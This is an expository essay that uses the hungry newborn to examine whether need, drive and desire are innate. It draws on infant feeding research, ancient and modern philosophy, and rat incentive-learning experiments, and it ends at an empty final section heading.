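# Are Need and Desire Innate? The Infant Crying for Milk as a Test Case for Motivation and Agency

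## From an empty stomach to a cry: need, drive, desire and agency

A healthy newborn searches for the nipple, sucks, and cries for milk before anyone has taught it to. Philosophers and psychologists use this behaviour to ask whether a creature is born wanting things, or is born with bodily needs and some reflexes and comes to want things later. The hungry infant is a useful test case because it has had hardly any time to learn, has no language, and depends on other people for all its food. It is also a difficult case because the infant cannot report what it wants or feels, so researchers have to rely on its body and behaviour.

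People say interchangeably that a crying baby needs milk, is hungry, wants to be fed and is asking for milk. These are different claims, and a single feed is enough to show how they differ.

### One feed, from start to finish

The example here is a two-day-old girl, born at term and breastfed, who last fed a couple of hours ago. Until birth, the placenta supplied her with glucose continuously. Now she gets her energy from meals, and between them she lives on what remains of the last one and on her own stores. At first, newborns usually take in less energy than they use. Takahashi, Uvnäs-Moberg and colleagues (2021), in *Epidural Analgesia With or Without Oxytocin, but Not Oxytocin Alone*, filmed 41 mothers and babies at a breastfeed one to two days after birth. By then the babies had lost a median of 3.4 per cent of their birth weight, though part of such a loss is water.

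The body responds to a shortfall of energy through homeostasis, the process of keeping a bodily variable, such as stored energy, near a set value. A thermostat works in the same way, turning the boiler on when the room falls below the set temperature and keeping it on until the room reaches that temperature again. An infant needs milk to restore her energy but cannot fetch it, so this process depends on another person to feed her.

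*The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (Crandall, Loch and colleagues, 2025) reviews the hormones involved in hunger. Cells in the stomach and gut release ghrelin, which stimulates appetite. Leptin, which comes mainly from fat tissue, inhibits hunger signals and increases the energy the body burns. In six-month-olds, ghrelin levels are higher the longer the infant has gone without food. Leptin levels correlate with the size of the fat stores, though only weakly in the first six months. *Appetite-regulating hormone trajectories and relationships with fat mass development in term-born infants* reports that between three and six months ghrelin rises, while leptin and peptide YY, a gut hormone that promotes fullness, fall. Many of these measurements come from infants aged three months or older, so conclusions about a two-day-old's hormones are partly extrapolated.

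Feeding experiments give more direct evidence that young infants regulate their energy intake and do not simply drink until they are full. In one randomised trial that Crandall and colleagues describe, infants under two months old received a formula with less energy and protein than usual. According to their parents' records, they drank more of it, and over four months they took in as much energy as infants on ordinary formula. This regulation has limits, however. In older studies that diluted the milk much further, infants drank more but still fell short on energy and gained less weight. When researchers offered feeds more often, infants took in about 5 kilocalories more per kilogram of body weight over six hours and did not cut back to compensate.

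Our two-day-old now begins to stir. Her arms flex, her eyes may open, and she starts to root, lifting her head and turning it from side to side with her mouth open. A touch on the cheek triggers rooting, but hunger and smells make it easier to trigger, so the reflex already depends on the state of the body. In an earlier study of mothers who had given birth without medication, Takahashi's group found that the behaviours before a feed came in a regular order: rooting, hand to mouth, licking the nipple, then moving a hand from the breast to the mouth. The babies had gone through the same order in the first hour after birth, but more slowly. Babies in that study who had lost more weight also rooted for longer, as one would expect if a deficit strengthens the tendency to feed. But in the group's 2021 sample, which included mothers who had had epidurals, greater weight loss went with shorter rooting.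 A baby who roots poorly may feed poorly and lose weight for that reason, so we can't tell from this correlation which causes which.

If no milk comes, she fusses and then cries. Health advice treats crying as the last stage. *Sleep SAAF responsive parenting intervention improves mothers’ feeding practices* describes a trial in which mothers learned to look for rooting, mouthing and hands at the mouth. They also learned that crying is the final sign of hunger, and sometimes not a sign of hunger at all. The order of the middle steps is less certain than this advice suggests. *Comparison of mothers’ perceptions of hunger cues in 3-month-old infant* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) classes an open mouth and drooling as early cues, hand sucking as an active cue, and frantic head-turning, which looks much like rooting, as a late cue, along with crying.

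Once she latches on, her sucking makes her mother release pulses of oxytocin, which squeeze milk out of the breast. After some minutes she lets go of the nipple, turns away or falls asleep. White-Traut, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *Descriptive Longitudinal Pilot Study*, used a checklist of hunger and fullness for preterm infants that lists relaxed fingers, limp muscles, a blank face, drowsiness and sleep as signs of fullness. Researchers distinguish satiation, the process that ends a meal, from satiety, the fullness afterwards that delays the next meal. The cycle starts again when satiety wears off.

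### Need, drive, desire, agency

At every point in this feed the baby needs milk. A need is something an organism must have to live or function, whether or not it feels or wants anything. A houseplant, for example, needs water but doesn't want it. The baby needs energy just as much while she sleeps, and would need it just as much under an anaesthetic, when she could do nothing to get it.

A drive is an internal state, raised by a bodily deficit, that makes certain behaviour or learning more likely without itself representing a particular goal. Some needs produce no such state. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C, but the deficiency doesn't make him seek out lemons. A shortage of energy does change behaviour, even in a sleeping newborn. In 1966 Turkewitz and colleagues watched the hands of 35 newborn girls for five minutes before a feed and five minutes after it. Closing movements made up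 a larger share of all hand movements before the feed, in both sleeping and waking babies. The study did not report whether the observers knew which babies had eaten, so it is weak evidence by present standards. If the result is right, it is a good example of a drive, because hunger changes how a sleeping baby moves her hands without any sign that she is pursuing a goal.

A desire is a mental state that is directed at an outcome and moves its subject to bring that outcome about. A drive can be present without a desire. An adult who has missed lunch may be restless and short-tempered for an hour before she realises why. When she thinks of the sandwich in the fridge and gets up, her state is now directed at something. Philosophers disagree about what else a desire requires. Some require only a disposition to do what would bring the outcome about if one's beliefs were true. Others require a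 disposition to take pleasure in the outcome, or hold that the outcome must seem good to the one who desires it. This last condition is the hardest for a newborn to meet, as it is for cats and dogs. But even the first condition involves beliefs, and it is not clear that a two-day-old has any.

It is also unclear what the infant would be desiring. An ordinary feed brings milk, the breast, sucking and relief from an unpleasant state all at once, so her behaviour alone does not show which of them she wants. Whichever it is, the desire would presumably be underived, meaning not held for the sake of some further desire, because a newborn has no plans like those of an adult who wants coffee in order to stay awake for a meeting.

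Research on eating distinguishes liking food, which is enjoying it once it is in the mouth, from wanting it, which is being motivated to get it. Newborns make more of the facial expressions associated with liking when they taste sugar solution than when they taste water or something bitter. Crandall and colleagues describe the standard laboratory measure of wanting as how much work a subject will do for food. In the infant version, which starts at nine months, the child presses a button for a favourite snack. There is therefore good evidence of liking in the first weeks, but no comparable test of wanting at that age.

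Agency is the capacity to act for goals. Psychologists look for it in goal-directed action, which depends both on what the agent expects the action to bring about and on how much the agent values that outcome at the time. Someone can have a desire with almost no ability to act on it, as when a completely paralysed patient wants a drink. A newborn's cry presents the opposite case, because it reliably gets a result but may not involve agency. A kettle's whistle also brings someone to the kitchen, but the kettle doesn't whistle for that purpose. The baby's crying counts as agency only if she cries because of what crying will achieve.

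As a working definition, innate means not acquired by learning, which is different from being present at birth. Teeth and puberty come later without being learned, and babies learn some things before they are born. Mennella and colleagues (2001) asked some pregnant women to drink carrot juice, and months later their infants made fewer faces of dislike at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain cereal. So a two-day-old's rooting and crying are evidence that the behaviour is innate, but they don't prove it.

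### How anyone knows that a baby is hungry

All of this assumed that the baby was hungry. In *Communicating hunger and satiation in the first 2 years of life*, McNally, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (2015) reviewed how infants express hunger and fullness and what affects how adults perceive these signals. After excluding three papers for low quality, they were left with 27, dating from 1966 to 2013. They describe the literature as small, too varied in its methods to compare easily, and in some cases of fairly low quality.

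One of the 27 papers lists 20 types of hunger cue and 28 types of fullness cue. These cues differ with age, sex, genes and feeding method, and from one meal to the next in the same child. A cue's meaning can also reverse with age. Two-week-olds go slack after a feed, whereas older infants move about more after a feed than before it.

McNally and colleagues found no validated instrument for measuring how hungry an infant is. The only validated observation scale among those they examined mainly rates how well the caregiver responds. How much a child eats is not a reliable measure of hunger either, because it also depends on how much the child likes the food. One-year-olds in a study by Young and Drewett finished dessert in about half the time they took over the main course and refused it about half as often, although they were already partly full. In the Baby Eating Behaviour Questionnaire,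 which researchers now use most, parents report on an infant's general appetite, not its hunger at a given moment.

That leaves the mother's judgement, which depends on a good deal besides the baby. In focus groups with 29 mothers, some said they could recognise a "hungry cry", but they explained that they did so by the time of day, not the sound. Whether the sound differs with the cause is a question for acoustic studies. In 1986, Wright asked 30 breastfeeding mothers about their babies' hunger. All the mothers of boys said it varied over the day, compared with about half the mothers of girls, yet weighing the babies before and after feeds showed that both sexes drank fairly constant amounts. Later work complicates this, since milk for boys may be richer in energy, so boys and girls who drink equal volumes may not get equal energy.

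Many parents assume that a crying baby is hungry. Gross, Fierman and colleagues (2010), in *Maternal Perceptions of Infant Hunger, Satiety, and Pressuring Feeding Styles*, surveyed 368 Latina mothers in a New York nutrition programme for low-income families, and 72 per cent believed that a crying baby must be hungry. Mothers who believed this had about two and a half times the odds of also believing that a baby should always finish the bottle. The 72 per cent figure comes from one population and a strongly worded question, but *Reported infant feeding practices and contextual influences on breastfeeding*, an interview study in South Africa, also found that mothers and their relatives usually assumed hunger to be the main reason for crying. When Zhao and colleagues asked 326 Chinese mothers the milder question of which signs show that their baby wants to feed, 68 per cent of those who breastfed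 and 79 per cent of those who used formula included crying.

Researchers, too, often rely on mothers to judge when a baby is hungry. The mothers in the study by Takahashi and colleagues called the research midwives when they felt that the baby wanted to feed. Tan, Sturza and colleagues (2026), in *Primarily Null Associations Between the Nursing Child Assessment Feeding Scale*, likewise began each observed feed in an American cohort when the mother indicated that her infant was hungry. Much of what researchers know about the behaviour of hungry babies therefore comes from babies whose mothers judged them to be hungry. Blood tests provide only a slight check on these judgements, because ghrelin levels at six months correlate only weakly with mothers' reports of how often their infants are hungry.

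Observers, then, infer hunger from a cry, and they can have good grounds for doing so. A mother may know that the last feed was three hours ago and have seen the baby rooting before the crying began. In Wright's study, the hunger ratings of 9 out of 14 mothers tracked how much their babies then drank. But the usual explanation, that the baby is crying because she wants milk, also infers a desire from the hunger. Time since the last feed, hormone levels and the amount drunk are evidence about whether a baby is short of energy and whether the shortage is affecting her behaviour, but they do not show whether she has a goal.

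### Three views of the same cry

The main views differ over this further inference. On one view, hunger is a desire from birth, so the newborn already wants milk and learning only improves her ways of getting it. On another, hunger begins as an innate drive, and the infant comes to desire milk by drinking it when hungry and learning its value to her. On the third, desire requires thought, language or dealings with other people, so the newborn has only a need and a set of reflexes until these develop.

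Their holders part on four points:

- what is innate: a desire for food, a drive with no object, or only the reflexes of rooting, sucking and crying;
- whether newborns act for goals, or behave in ways that merely have useful results;
- what a cry communicates: a request, a signal of the baby's condition, or nothing until an adult gives it a meaning;
- whether the newborn feels her hunger, or has a bodily state that works on her behaviour without her feeling anything.

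## The view that hunger is a desire from birth

Greek and Roman philosophers looked to infants for evidence about how adults should live. A newborn has had no time to pick up opinions, so they reasoned that whatever she pursues, she pursues by nature. The Epicureans held that she pursues pleasure and their rivals the Stoics that she pursues her own preservation, but both assumed that she already wants something.

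### Arguments from the cradle

In *De Finibus Book I* (1931 translation), a dialogue from 45 BC, Cicero has a character named Torquatus present the Epicurean case. Torquatus argues that every animal seeks pleasure from birth and avoids pain as far as it can, and continues to do so unless something perverts it. Epicurus thought this needed no more proof than that fire is hot or honey sweet. Torquatus adds that getting rid of an uneasiness is itself a pleasure, so food and drink please us by ending hunger and thirst. He holds that complete freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, which implies that a baby who has fed and fallen asleep at the breast has everything she wanted.

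Strictly, though, she wanted pleasure, and milk was only the means to it. This makes the first feed hard to explain, because a baby who has never tasted milk can't be seeking a pleasure she remembers or expects from it. An Epicurean could answer that she is recoiling from the discomfort of hunger, and that sucking is simply how her body responds. But then the innate desire is only for relief, and the sucking might be a reflex.

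In the third book of Cicero's *De Finibus*, the Stoic speaker, Cato, argues that infants desire what is good for their health and reject the opposite before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. He reasons that they could not do this unless they were attached to their own constitution, roughly their body and the way it works, and feared its destruction. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, reports the same doctrine and adds that pleasure, if an animal feels it at all, is a by-product that comes after the animal has found what suits it. As *Stoic Children* points out, none of the 700 books credited to Chrysippus, the central figure of the early school, has survived, so historians have to reconstruct the Stoic argument from later reports like these.

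Babies root and suck before their first taste of milk, which favours the Stoics. But Cato also says that infants could not desire anything without self-consciousness, so an opponent can argue that newborns have no desires because they have no self-consciousness. Diogenes Laertius gives a version that is easier to defend, quoting Chrysippus as saying that the dearest thing to every animal is its own constitution and its consciousness of that constitution. This might require only some awareness of one's own body, which is much less than being able to think of oneself as "I".

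In the second book, Cicero speaks for himself and objects that animals are poor judges of what is good, since their instincts can be bad by nature, just as a stick can grow crooked without anyone bending it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a baby's behaviour that pleasure is the highest good, but it leaves open whether babies seek pleasure. On that question he agrees with the Stoics that nature moves the infant to love and preserve itself.

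Stoic doctrine could also support the opposite view. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics held that nature governs plants without impulse or sensation, and that some processes in humans work the same way. In their view, animals also have impulse, which leads them to look for food. A newborn's sucking could be either a plant-like process or the result of impulse, and neither school had a test to determine which.

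### Augustine and Locke

In *The Confessions of Saint Augustine*, written around the year 400, Augustine described his infancy, which he could not remember but pieced together from what others told him and from watching other babies. At first, he writes, he knew only how to suck, to lie quiet when he was full and to cry when in pain. Later, little by little, he realised where he was and wished to tell people what he wanted. He couldn't, because his wants were inside him and the people were outside. So he flung his limbs about and cried, and when his elders did not obey him, he took revenge by crying.

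Augustine asks whether he sinned as an infant in crying for the breast, and answers that his behavior deserved rebuke, although he could not have understood one. He had also seen a baby, too young to speak, turn livid with jealousy as it watched another infant at the breast, though there was plenty of milk. If he read that baby correctly, it wanted something beyond food before it could speak. But Augustine inferred the jealousy from the baby's face, and he does not give its age. His account is better evidence for desire before speech than for desire at birth, because someone who thinks newborns have only reflexes could accept everything he says about the earliest stage.

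In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), Locke denied that people are born with any ideas or principles in their minds, but he allowed that nature has given them a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery. He wrote that these are innate, but that they are inclinations of the appetite and not truths printed on the understanding. He added that people find some things welcome and others unwelcome from their first sensations. Locke used these inclinations to argue against innate knowledge, because everyone feels their influence constantly, and if we had innate knowledge, we would notice its influence just as constantly.

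On Locke's view, a baby can desire happiness from birth without any innate knowledge, even of what milk is. But the desire for happiness is very general. If milk comes to matter to her because it makes her happy, then she acquires the desire for milk, and Locke is close to those who think that hunger begins as a drive. His remark about the first sensations also allows for something more specific, such as an innate liking for sweet tastes, which newborns' facial expressions do seem to show.

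### Matthen's case that hunger is a desire

A modern defender of the view has to define desire and show that hunger fits the definition. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), Matthen argues that hunger is a pure, underived desire to eat. By "pure" he means that it does not depend on being joined to another kind of mental state, unlike an itch, which might be both a sensation and a desire to scratch. His examples are hungry adults, dogs and rats, not babies. But he describes the system that produces hunger as carrying out an innate strategy for feeding, so it is reasonable to ask whether his account also fits newborns.

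Matthen begins by contrasting how the body regulates temperature and energy. An animal that gets too cold shivers automatically. Eating, stopping and going without food are voluntary, so the body can only regulate its energy by making the animal want to eat or stop. In Matthen's account, appetite determines when and how much the animal eats by producing hunger and fullness, while pleasure and disgust determine what it eats.

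Matthen then gives two definitions of desire. According to the first, a desire for an outcome is a psychological state that represents the outcome in a way that merely being in the state gives its subject a defeasible reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to bring the outcome about. Most animals do not reason, so for them he replaces "gives a reason" with "motivates". The second definition, which he adapts from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, concerns learning. An underived desire for an outcome is a current psychological state that rewards an action for leading to that outcome, so that the subject learns to repeat the action when it is in the same state and circumstances.

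To show that hunger meets the first definition, Matthen imagines that it is one o'clock and he has had only coffee since seven. In the normal case, he notices that he is hungry and eats. In a second case, he is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he doesn't notice his hunger, and he doesn't eat. He argues that this separates hunger from addiction and absent-minded snacking, which can affect behavior without any awareness of the state behind them. In a third case, he notices his hunger but easily puts off eating because he is due at a doctoral examination, which shows hunger competing with other reasons. For the second definition, he imagines wandering hungry down an obscure street in a strange city and finding something delicious. The next time he was hungry there, he would be more likely to take that street.

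The case of the absorbed reader is the least convincing. Matthen says that unnoticed hunger has no effects, but an adult can be short-tempered for an hour before realising that he has missed lunch, which suggests that it has some. If Turkewitz and colleagues were right that hungry newborns close their hands more even while asleep, then hunger has effects during sleep too. Matthen could reply that the bodily state causes these effects, not the desire. In that case, restlessness in a hungry baby is not by itself evidence that she wants anything.

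### Four features of hunger

Matthen supports the definitions with four observations about hunger. The first is that hunger moves us to eat without further thoughts. His dog eats what is in the bowl without knowing that food restores its energy, that food is good for it, or that eating will make it less hungry. It also holds back if something distracts it or if he has trained it to wait for a command. This makes it much easier for a newborn's hunger to count as a desire, since she would not have to know what milk does for her. She would still have to recognise that food is there, as the dog does.

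The second is that to feel hungry is to be hungry, so hunger is not the same as needing food. For Matthen, hunger is the feeling of wanting to eat that comes from the hormonal action typical of appetite. Some drugs raise levels of ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite, and he counts the resulting urge to eat as real hunger whether or not the patient is short of energy. A bored person who fancies a snack wants to eat but is not hungry in this sense, because the feeling has a different origin. A blood test therefore could not show that a newborn is hungry, because she must also feel something, and whether she does is disputed.

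Matthen's third observation is that a person says "I am hungry", not "my stomach is hungry". Pangs belong to the stomach, but hunger belongs to the whole person because it moves the whole person to act. Pangs come with urgent hunger, and someone can be ready for lunch at the usual time without them. The newborn is a harder case. Her hunger belongs to her in this way if her sucking is something she does, but not if it is a reflex of the mouth, like a knee jerk.

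The last claim is that hunger motivates one particular kind of behaviour. A sad person may mourn, look for solitude or bury himself in work, whereas a hungry person is moved to eat. This fits sucking well but not crying, which is not a way of eating and brings the baby food only through another person. An older child can cry for milk because she knows that crying brings it. If a two-day-old's crying also comes from a desire to eat, something must link that desire to crying, and she has hardly had time to learn the link. Crying is therefore harder to explain on Matthen's account than sucking, even though it seems to parents the clearest expression of wanting.

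### Three other accounts of hunger

Matthen argues against several philosophers who classify hunger differently. Schroeder, as Matthen reports him, holds that hunger is a temporary desire derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy at its set level. Schroeder attributes this standing desire to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control eating. Satisfying a derived desire is not rewarding in itself, so a hungry rat's reward would have to come from its return to energy balance. Matthen finds this implausible because food rewards rats and people immediately, while blood sugar takes time to recover.

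This disagreement is partly over the word "derived". For Matthen, a subject derives one desire from another by reasoning. For Schroeder, a desire is derived whenever a general disposition is applied to a particular condition, whether by reasoning or not. Presumably a newborn cannot reason from one desire to another, so any desire she had would be underived in Matthen's sense, and calling her hunger underived would add little. Patrick Butlin, who works more or less within Schroeder's framework, denies that hunger is a desire at all.

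As Matthen presents it, Dennis Stampe's account treats hunger as a conscious awareness of a bodily need, which causes the person to meet that need. Matthen objects that awareness of a fact does not move anyone to act unless they also have a desire. For example, someone can know that the car needs petrol and not care. He also objects that hunger often arises without any need. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell good food, and when they believe, even wrongly, that they ate little at their last meal. These occasions have no single fact in common for hunger to represent. Matthen thinks they are linked because each is a good time to eat under a forward-looking strategy.

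That second objection is weaker for a newborn, who has no usual mealtimes and probably no beliefs about her last meal, so her hunger may track her needs quite closely. But Matthen's point about looking ahead does apply to the end of the feed. Digestion takes time, so anyone who ate until the body had restored its energy stores would eat for hours and eat too much. The baby lets go of the nipple after some minutes, so something must stop her before the milk has become stored energy. This could be a loss of desire or a reflex set off by a full stomach.

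Colin Klein proposes that hunger is a command from the body. He thinks a command gives people a reason to act only if they accept the authority of its source, and that people do accept the body's authority. Matthen replies that hunger requires no such acceptance. This reply is particularly strong for infants, because it is hard to see what accepting an authority would mean for a two-day-old. Klein could say instead that the command makes a newborn act without giving her a reason, but then the command would be hard to distinguish from a drive.

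Klein also argues that hunger comes to us unbidden, as sensations do, whereas desires are products of judgement. Matthen accepts that hunger comes unbidden but denies that this stops it from being a desire, because people reason from their hunger: I am hungry, so other things being equal I should eat. This reply works for adults, but newborns make no such inferences, so Matthen has to rely on his claim that an animal's motivation plays the same role for it as reasons do for us.

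### Do newborns have to choose?

Matthen also argues that animals that move around need desires. Barnacles, corals and sponges stay in place and take in whatever reaches them, so they never have to choose between eating and resting. An animal that travels can get food from far away, but it can't forage, hide from a predator and sleep at the same time, so several bodily systems compete for the use of its body. Matthen proposes that each system produces a desire and the animal chooses between them. Desire also lets the animal learn from experience, for example by returning to a place where it once found food when it was hungry. The Stoics similarly said that animals have impulse, unlike plants, because animals have to go and look for their food.

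A newborn is closer to the barnacle in this respect, because she does not forage and other people bring her to the breast. But she still can't suck and scream at the same time, or do either in deep sleep, so something has to determine which of the three she does.

However, a baby need not be choosing when she switches between sleeping, sucking and crying. The strongest signal might determine what she does, just as her breathing stops briefly when she swallows because one reflex inhibits the other. Matthen is inconsistent about sleep, the main competitor to feeding in the first days of life. In one passage he lists it with breathing among the needs that automatic processes meet, and in another he counts it with eating among the activities that demand choice. If sleep is automatic, then a baby who dozes off halfway through a feed hasn't chosen rest over milk.

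A hungry newborn would give better evidence of choice if she put off feeding for the sake of something else, as Matthen does for the examination and his dog does when it waits for permission, and if she changed her mind when the stakes changed. The dog's test isn't available because nobody can train a two-day-old to wait for permission.

A defender can reply that the argument is about kinds of animals, not ages. Human beings have to choose, so evolution has given them desires, and a baby may be born with the whole system in place, just as she is born with legs before she can walk. This is possible, but the argument doesn't make it likely, because we can't tell when an ability appears from what it is for. Human beings also have to chew, but their teeth come in months after birth.

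The part of the argument about learning is more promising, because a newborn has things to learn, such as which ways of holding her head bring milk faster. If she repeats what worked because she was hungry and got milk, she seems to meet Matthen's second definition, and experimenters can test whether she does this. But a drive can also make learning more likely, and she would improve with practice in the same way if hunger merely made milk more rewarding. Showing that she has a desire would also require evidence that her hunger represents drinking milk as the outcome to bring about.

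### Trying to get, and being satisfied

Another approach is to define wanting by what a creature does. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. On her account, a movement towards a thing counts as trying to get it only if the creature is capable of sensation and knows, or at least thinks, that the thing is there. A plant that bends towards the light is therefore not trying to get the light. A baby who smells milk and turns her head towards it is arguably trying to get it, if the smell gives her anything that counts as knowledge. When she roots in an empty cot, there is no nipple for her to know about. Crying is even harder to describe as trying to get something, unless she has some idea that somebody might come.

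Bertrand Russell gave a less demanding account of desire in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), on which an animal need not know what it desires. He started from a hungry animal, which is restless until it finds food and then becomes quiet. Discomfort sets off a cycle of behaviour that continues until something ends it, and the animal desires whatever normally ends it. People too can be wrong about what they want and find out only when they get it. This account fits a newborn well. She stirs, roots and cries until someone feeds her, and then she goes quiet. On Russell's account, she wanted milk all along, even at her first feed, when she had no concept of milk.

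Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that Russell's theory misidentifies the object of desire. He wrote in *Philosophical Remarks* that if he wanted to eat an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, the theory would imply that he had originally wanted the punch. Similarly, a dummy can quieten a hungry baby for a while, and a baby who has cried for a long time may fall asleep exhausted, but few people would conclude that she had wanted the dummy or the exhaustion.

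Russell allowed that accidents could interrupt a cycle, so he could say that the punch interrupted the desire for the apple without satisfying it. But to tell an interruption from a satisfaction, we seem to need to know already what the desire was for. He might point out that the crying soon starts again after a dummy, while milk ends it for hours, but a sedative would end it for hours too. Or he might appeal to biology and say that a baby's restlessness exists to get her fed, which would rule out the dummy, the sedative and the punch as ways of satisfying her hunger. However, this tells us what her hunger is for in the sense that a heart is for pumping blood, and something can have a function in that sense without desiring anything.

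Matthen imagines the opposite case, a person with an eating disorder who knows that they will stay hungry however much they eat. This person still plainly wants to eat. So a desire can stop without being satisfied, and it can also continue after its subject has got what they wanted.

Russell's account is so undemanding that it also risks attributing desires to thermostats. He wrote about animals, but nothing else in his definition excludes machines. A thermostat keeps a heating cycle going until the room is warm, and cutting off the electricity would end the cycle without warming the room, much as a punch in the stomach can end hunger without food. Anscombe excludes the thermostat because it has no sensation and no knowledge of the room.

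Matthen's account also seems to exclude an ordinary thermostat, which reacts only when a room is already too cold, whereas hunger is also anticipatory. But some heating controllers switch the boiler on before a cold morning, and some learn how long a house takes to warm up. A boiler that heats both the radiators and the tap water may have to give one of them priority, though nobody would say that it chooses. Matthen's account still excludes such devices, because both of its definitions apply only to psychological states. We can safely assume that hunger is a psychological state in adults and dogs, but whether it is one in newborns is part of what the three views disagree on.

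## The view that hunger is an innate drive and desire is learned

Hunger could be a psychological state in newborns without being a desire. Butlin (2017) defends this position in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*. He classes hunger as a basic drive and argues that drives and desires influence action differently. In Matthen's summary, hunger influences action less directly than a desire would, by changing how rewarding things are to the animal.

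On this view, hunger makes milk rewarding to a newborn before she wants any. She comes to want milk by drinking it while hungry and finding out how good it is. Butlin thinks his account improves on Schroeder's because it sharply separates the drive for food from desires. One of his reasons for separating them comes from experiments on incentive learning, which means learning how much something is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

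### Rats in a new bodily state

If hunger is a desire for food, a rat that knows it can get food by pressing a lever should press more when it becomes hungry and less when it is full. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes several experiments in which rats did not do this.

In the earliest of them, Dickinson and Dawson (1988) trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them the lever again in an extinction test, in which pressing it earned nothing. Because the rats received no sugar solution during the test, they couldn't learn then how good it is for a thirsty rat and had to rely on what they already knew.

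A solution is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets. The rats pressed more if the lever had earned the solution, but only if they had previously consumed both foods while thirsty. Rats without that experience pressed about equally, whichever food the lever had earned. Although they had learned which action produced liquid, their thirst did not lead them to favour that action.

Balleine (1992) let half of his rats eat some pellets on a full stomach, then trained all of them, while hungry, to press a lever for pellets. After training, he gave some rats free access to food and kept the others without food for 22.5 hours a day. He then tested them all when pressing the lever no longer delivered pellets. Full rats that had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before training pressed less than hungry rats, while full rats without that experience pressed as much as hungry rats.

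This is the best evidence for Butlin's view. If hunger were the desire that makes a hungry rat press, the rats should have pressed less once they were no longer hungry. Instead, they seem to have kept acting on the high value they gave the pellets while hungry, because they had never learned that pellets are worth less to them when they are full. Balleine found the same effect when rats went from full to hungry, which is closer to an infant's situation. Rats that had learned to press while full did not press more when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

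Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with thirst, using 32 rats in four groups of eight. Before training, each rat drank a flavoured solution either while thirsty or after having as much water as it wanted. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. For the test, half were thirsty again and half had been given free access to water.

| State when the rat first drank the solution | State at the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
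|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the last row pressed reliably less than the rest. The group at 107 per cent did not differ significantly from the two thirsty groups, and it had only eight rats. When the researchers turned the solution back on, rats that were not thirsty pressed at 71 to 77 per cent of their training rate, against 85 to 96 per cent for thirsty rats. So the solution was less rewarding to rats that were not thirsty, but they had to drink it in that state to learn this.

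A further experiment by Lopez and colleagues rules out a simpler explanation, that the rats connected the test chamber with the drink and lost interest in everything in the chamber once the drink was worth less to them. The researchers trained 36 rats to press a lever for one flavour and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one of the flavours when thirsty and the other when not. When the rats were tested without being thirsty, they did less of the action that had earned the flavour they had tasted when not thirsty. Both flavours had come in the same chamber, so the rats must have remembered which action led to which drink. Their behaviour therefore looks goal-directed. Butlin's argument depends on this, because the experiments would show nothing about desire if the rats were pressing out of habit.

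Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues later replicated the result for hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. They also found that the size of the effect depends on how much training the rats have had.

### What hunger changes without learning

Hunger also has effects that do not depend on experience. In Balleine's experiments, rats' visits to the food tray changed as soon as their hunger did, even when their lever pressing for the same food stayed the same. This fits Butlin's claim well if a drive acts directly on simple approach and influences learned actions only through the value the animal has learned to give the food.

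*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, discusses a result that seems to conflict with the lever experiments. According to the essay, researchers taught rats that a stick's appearance meant a spray of very salty water, then injected them with chemicals that produce a feeling of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without any spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it. They had never tasted salt while deprived of it, so they could not have learned how good it would taste in that state.

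The results may differ because a rat has to act for the sake of an outcome to get food from a lever, whereas the stick only signalled salt that the rats did not have to do anything to get. A bodily need might make the signals of a useful food attractive at once, while the value that guides choices between actions has to be learned. That would preserve Butlin's distinction. Gnawing the stick is poor evidence of a desire, since it does nothing to produce salt. But the salt-deprived rats were drawn to something quite specific, which suggests that an innate drive can be more selective than mere restlessness. A newborn who turns towards the smell of milk may be in a similar state.

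One result about hunger is harder for Butlin to explain. When experimenters trained thirsty rats to work for sugar solution and salt water, and then made them hungry, the rats favoured the action that had earned sugar, without the tasting sessions that rats need when they switch from hunger to thirst. The rats may have already learned what sugar is worth to a hungry animal, because thirsty rats eat less dry food and so are often somewhat hungry too. If they had not, then hunger can sometimes guide choices directly, and the line between drive and desire is less sharp than Butlin wants.

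### Learning to look for water

Adult rats have eaten and drunk many times before an experiment begins, so young rats give a better idea of what an animal can do without that experience. In *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000) studied rats at about the age of weaning. The rat's body responds to dehydration very soon after birth, yet these young rats did not look for water when dehydrated. Preventing dehydration early in life delayed this behaviour further, but a single experience of getting water while dehydrated could be enough to establish it.

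Myers and Hall (2001) found that weanling rats must drink while dehydrated to acquire such a response, just as Balleine's rats had to eat the pellets in the state in which he would later test them.

According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, of Hall's research project, newborn rats can lick, lap and swallow, and soon after birth dehydration makes them take in more of a liquid put into their mouths. They begin to seek water only after weaning, through experience. These animals have a need from birth and soon afterwards a drive that strengthens their reflexes, but they show no sign of a desire for water until they have learned what it does for them.

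Changizi, McGehee and Hall (2002) concluded that young rats must also learn to look for food when they are short of it. However, finding solid food is a different problem from finding a nipple. An unweaned rat can learn about water later because milk gives it both food and water. But a newborn mammal can't rely on learning to get milk, because it has to get its first feed before it has any experience of feeding. Mammals could have evolved to get this first feed through reflexes and an attentive mother, or through an innate desire for milk, and the experiments on weaned rats do not show which.

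### Reward as a fall in need

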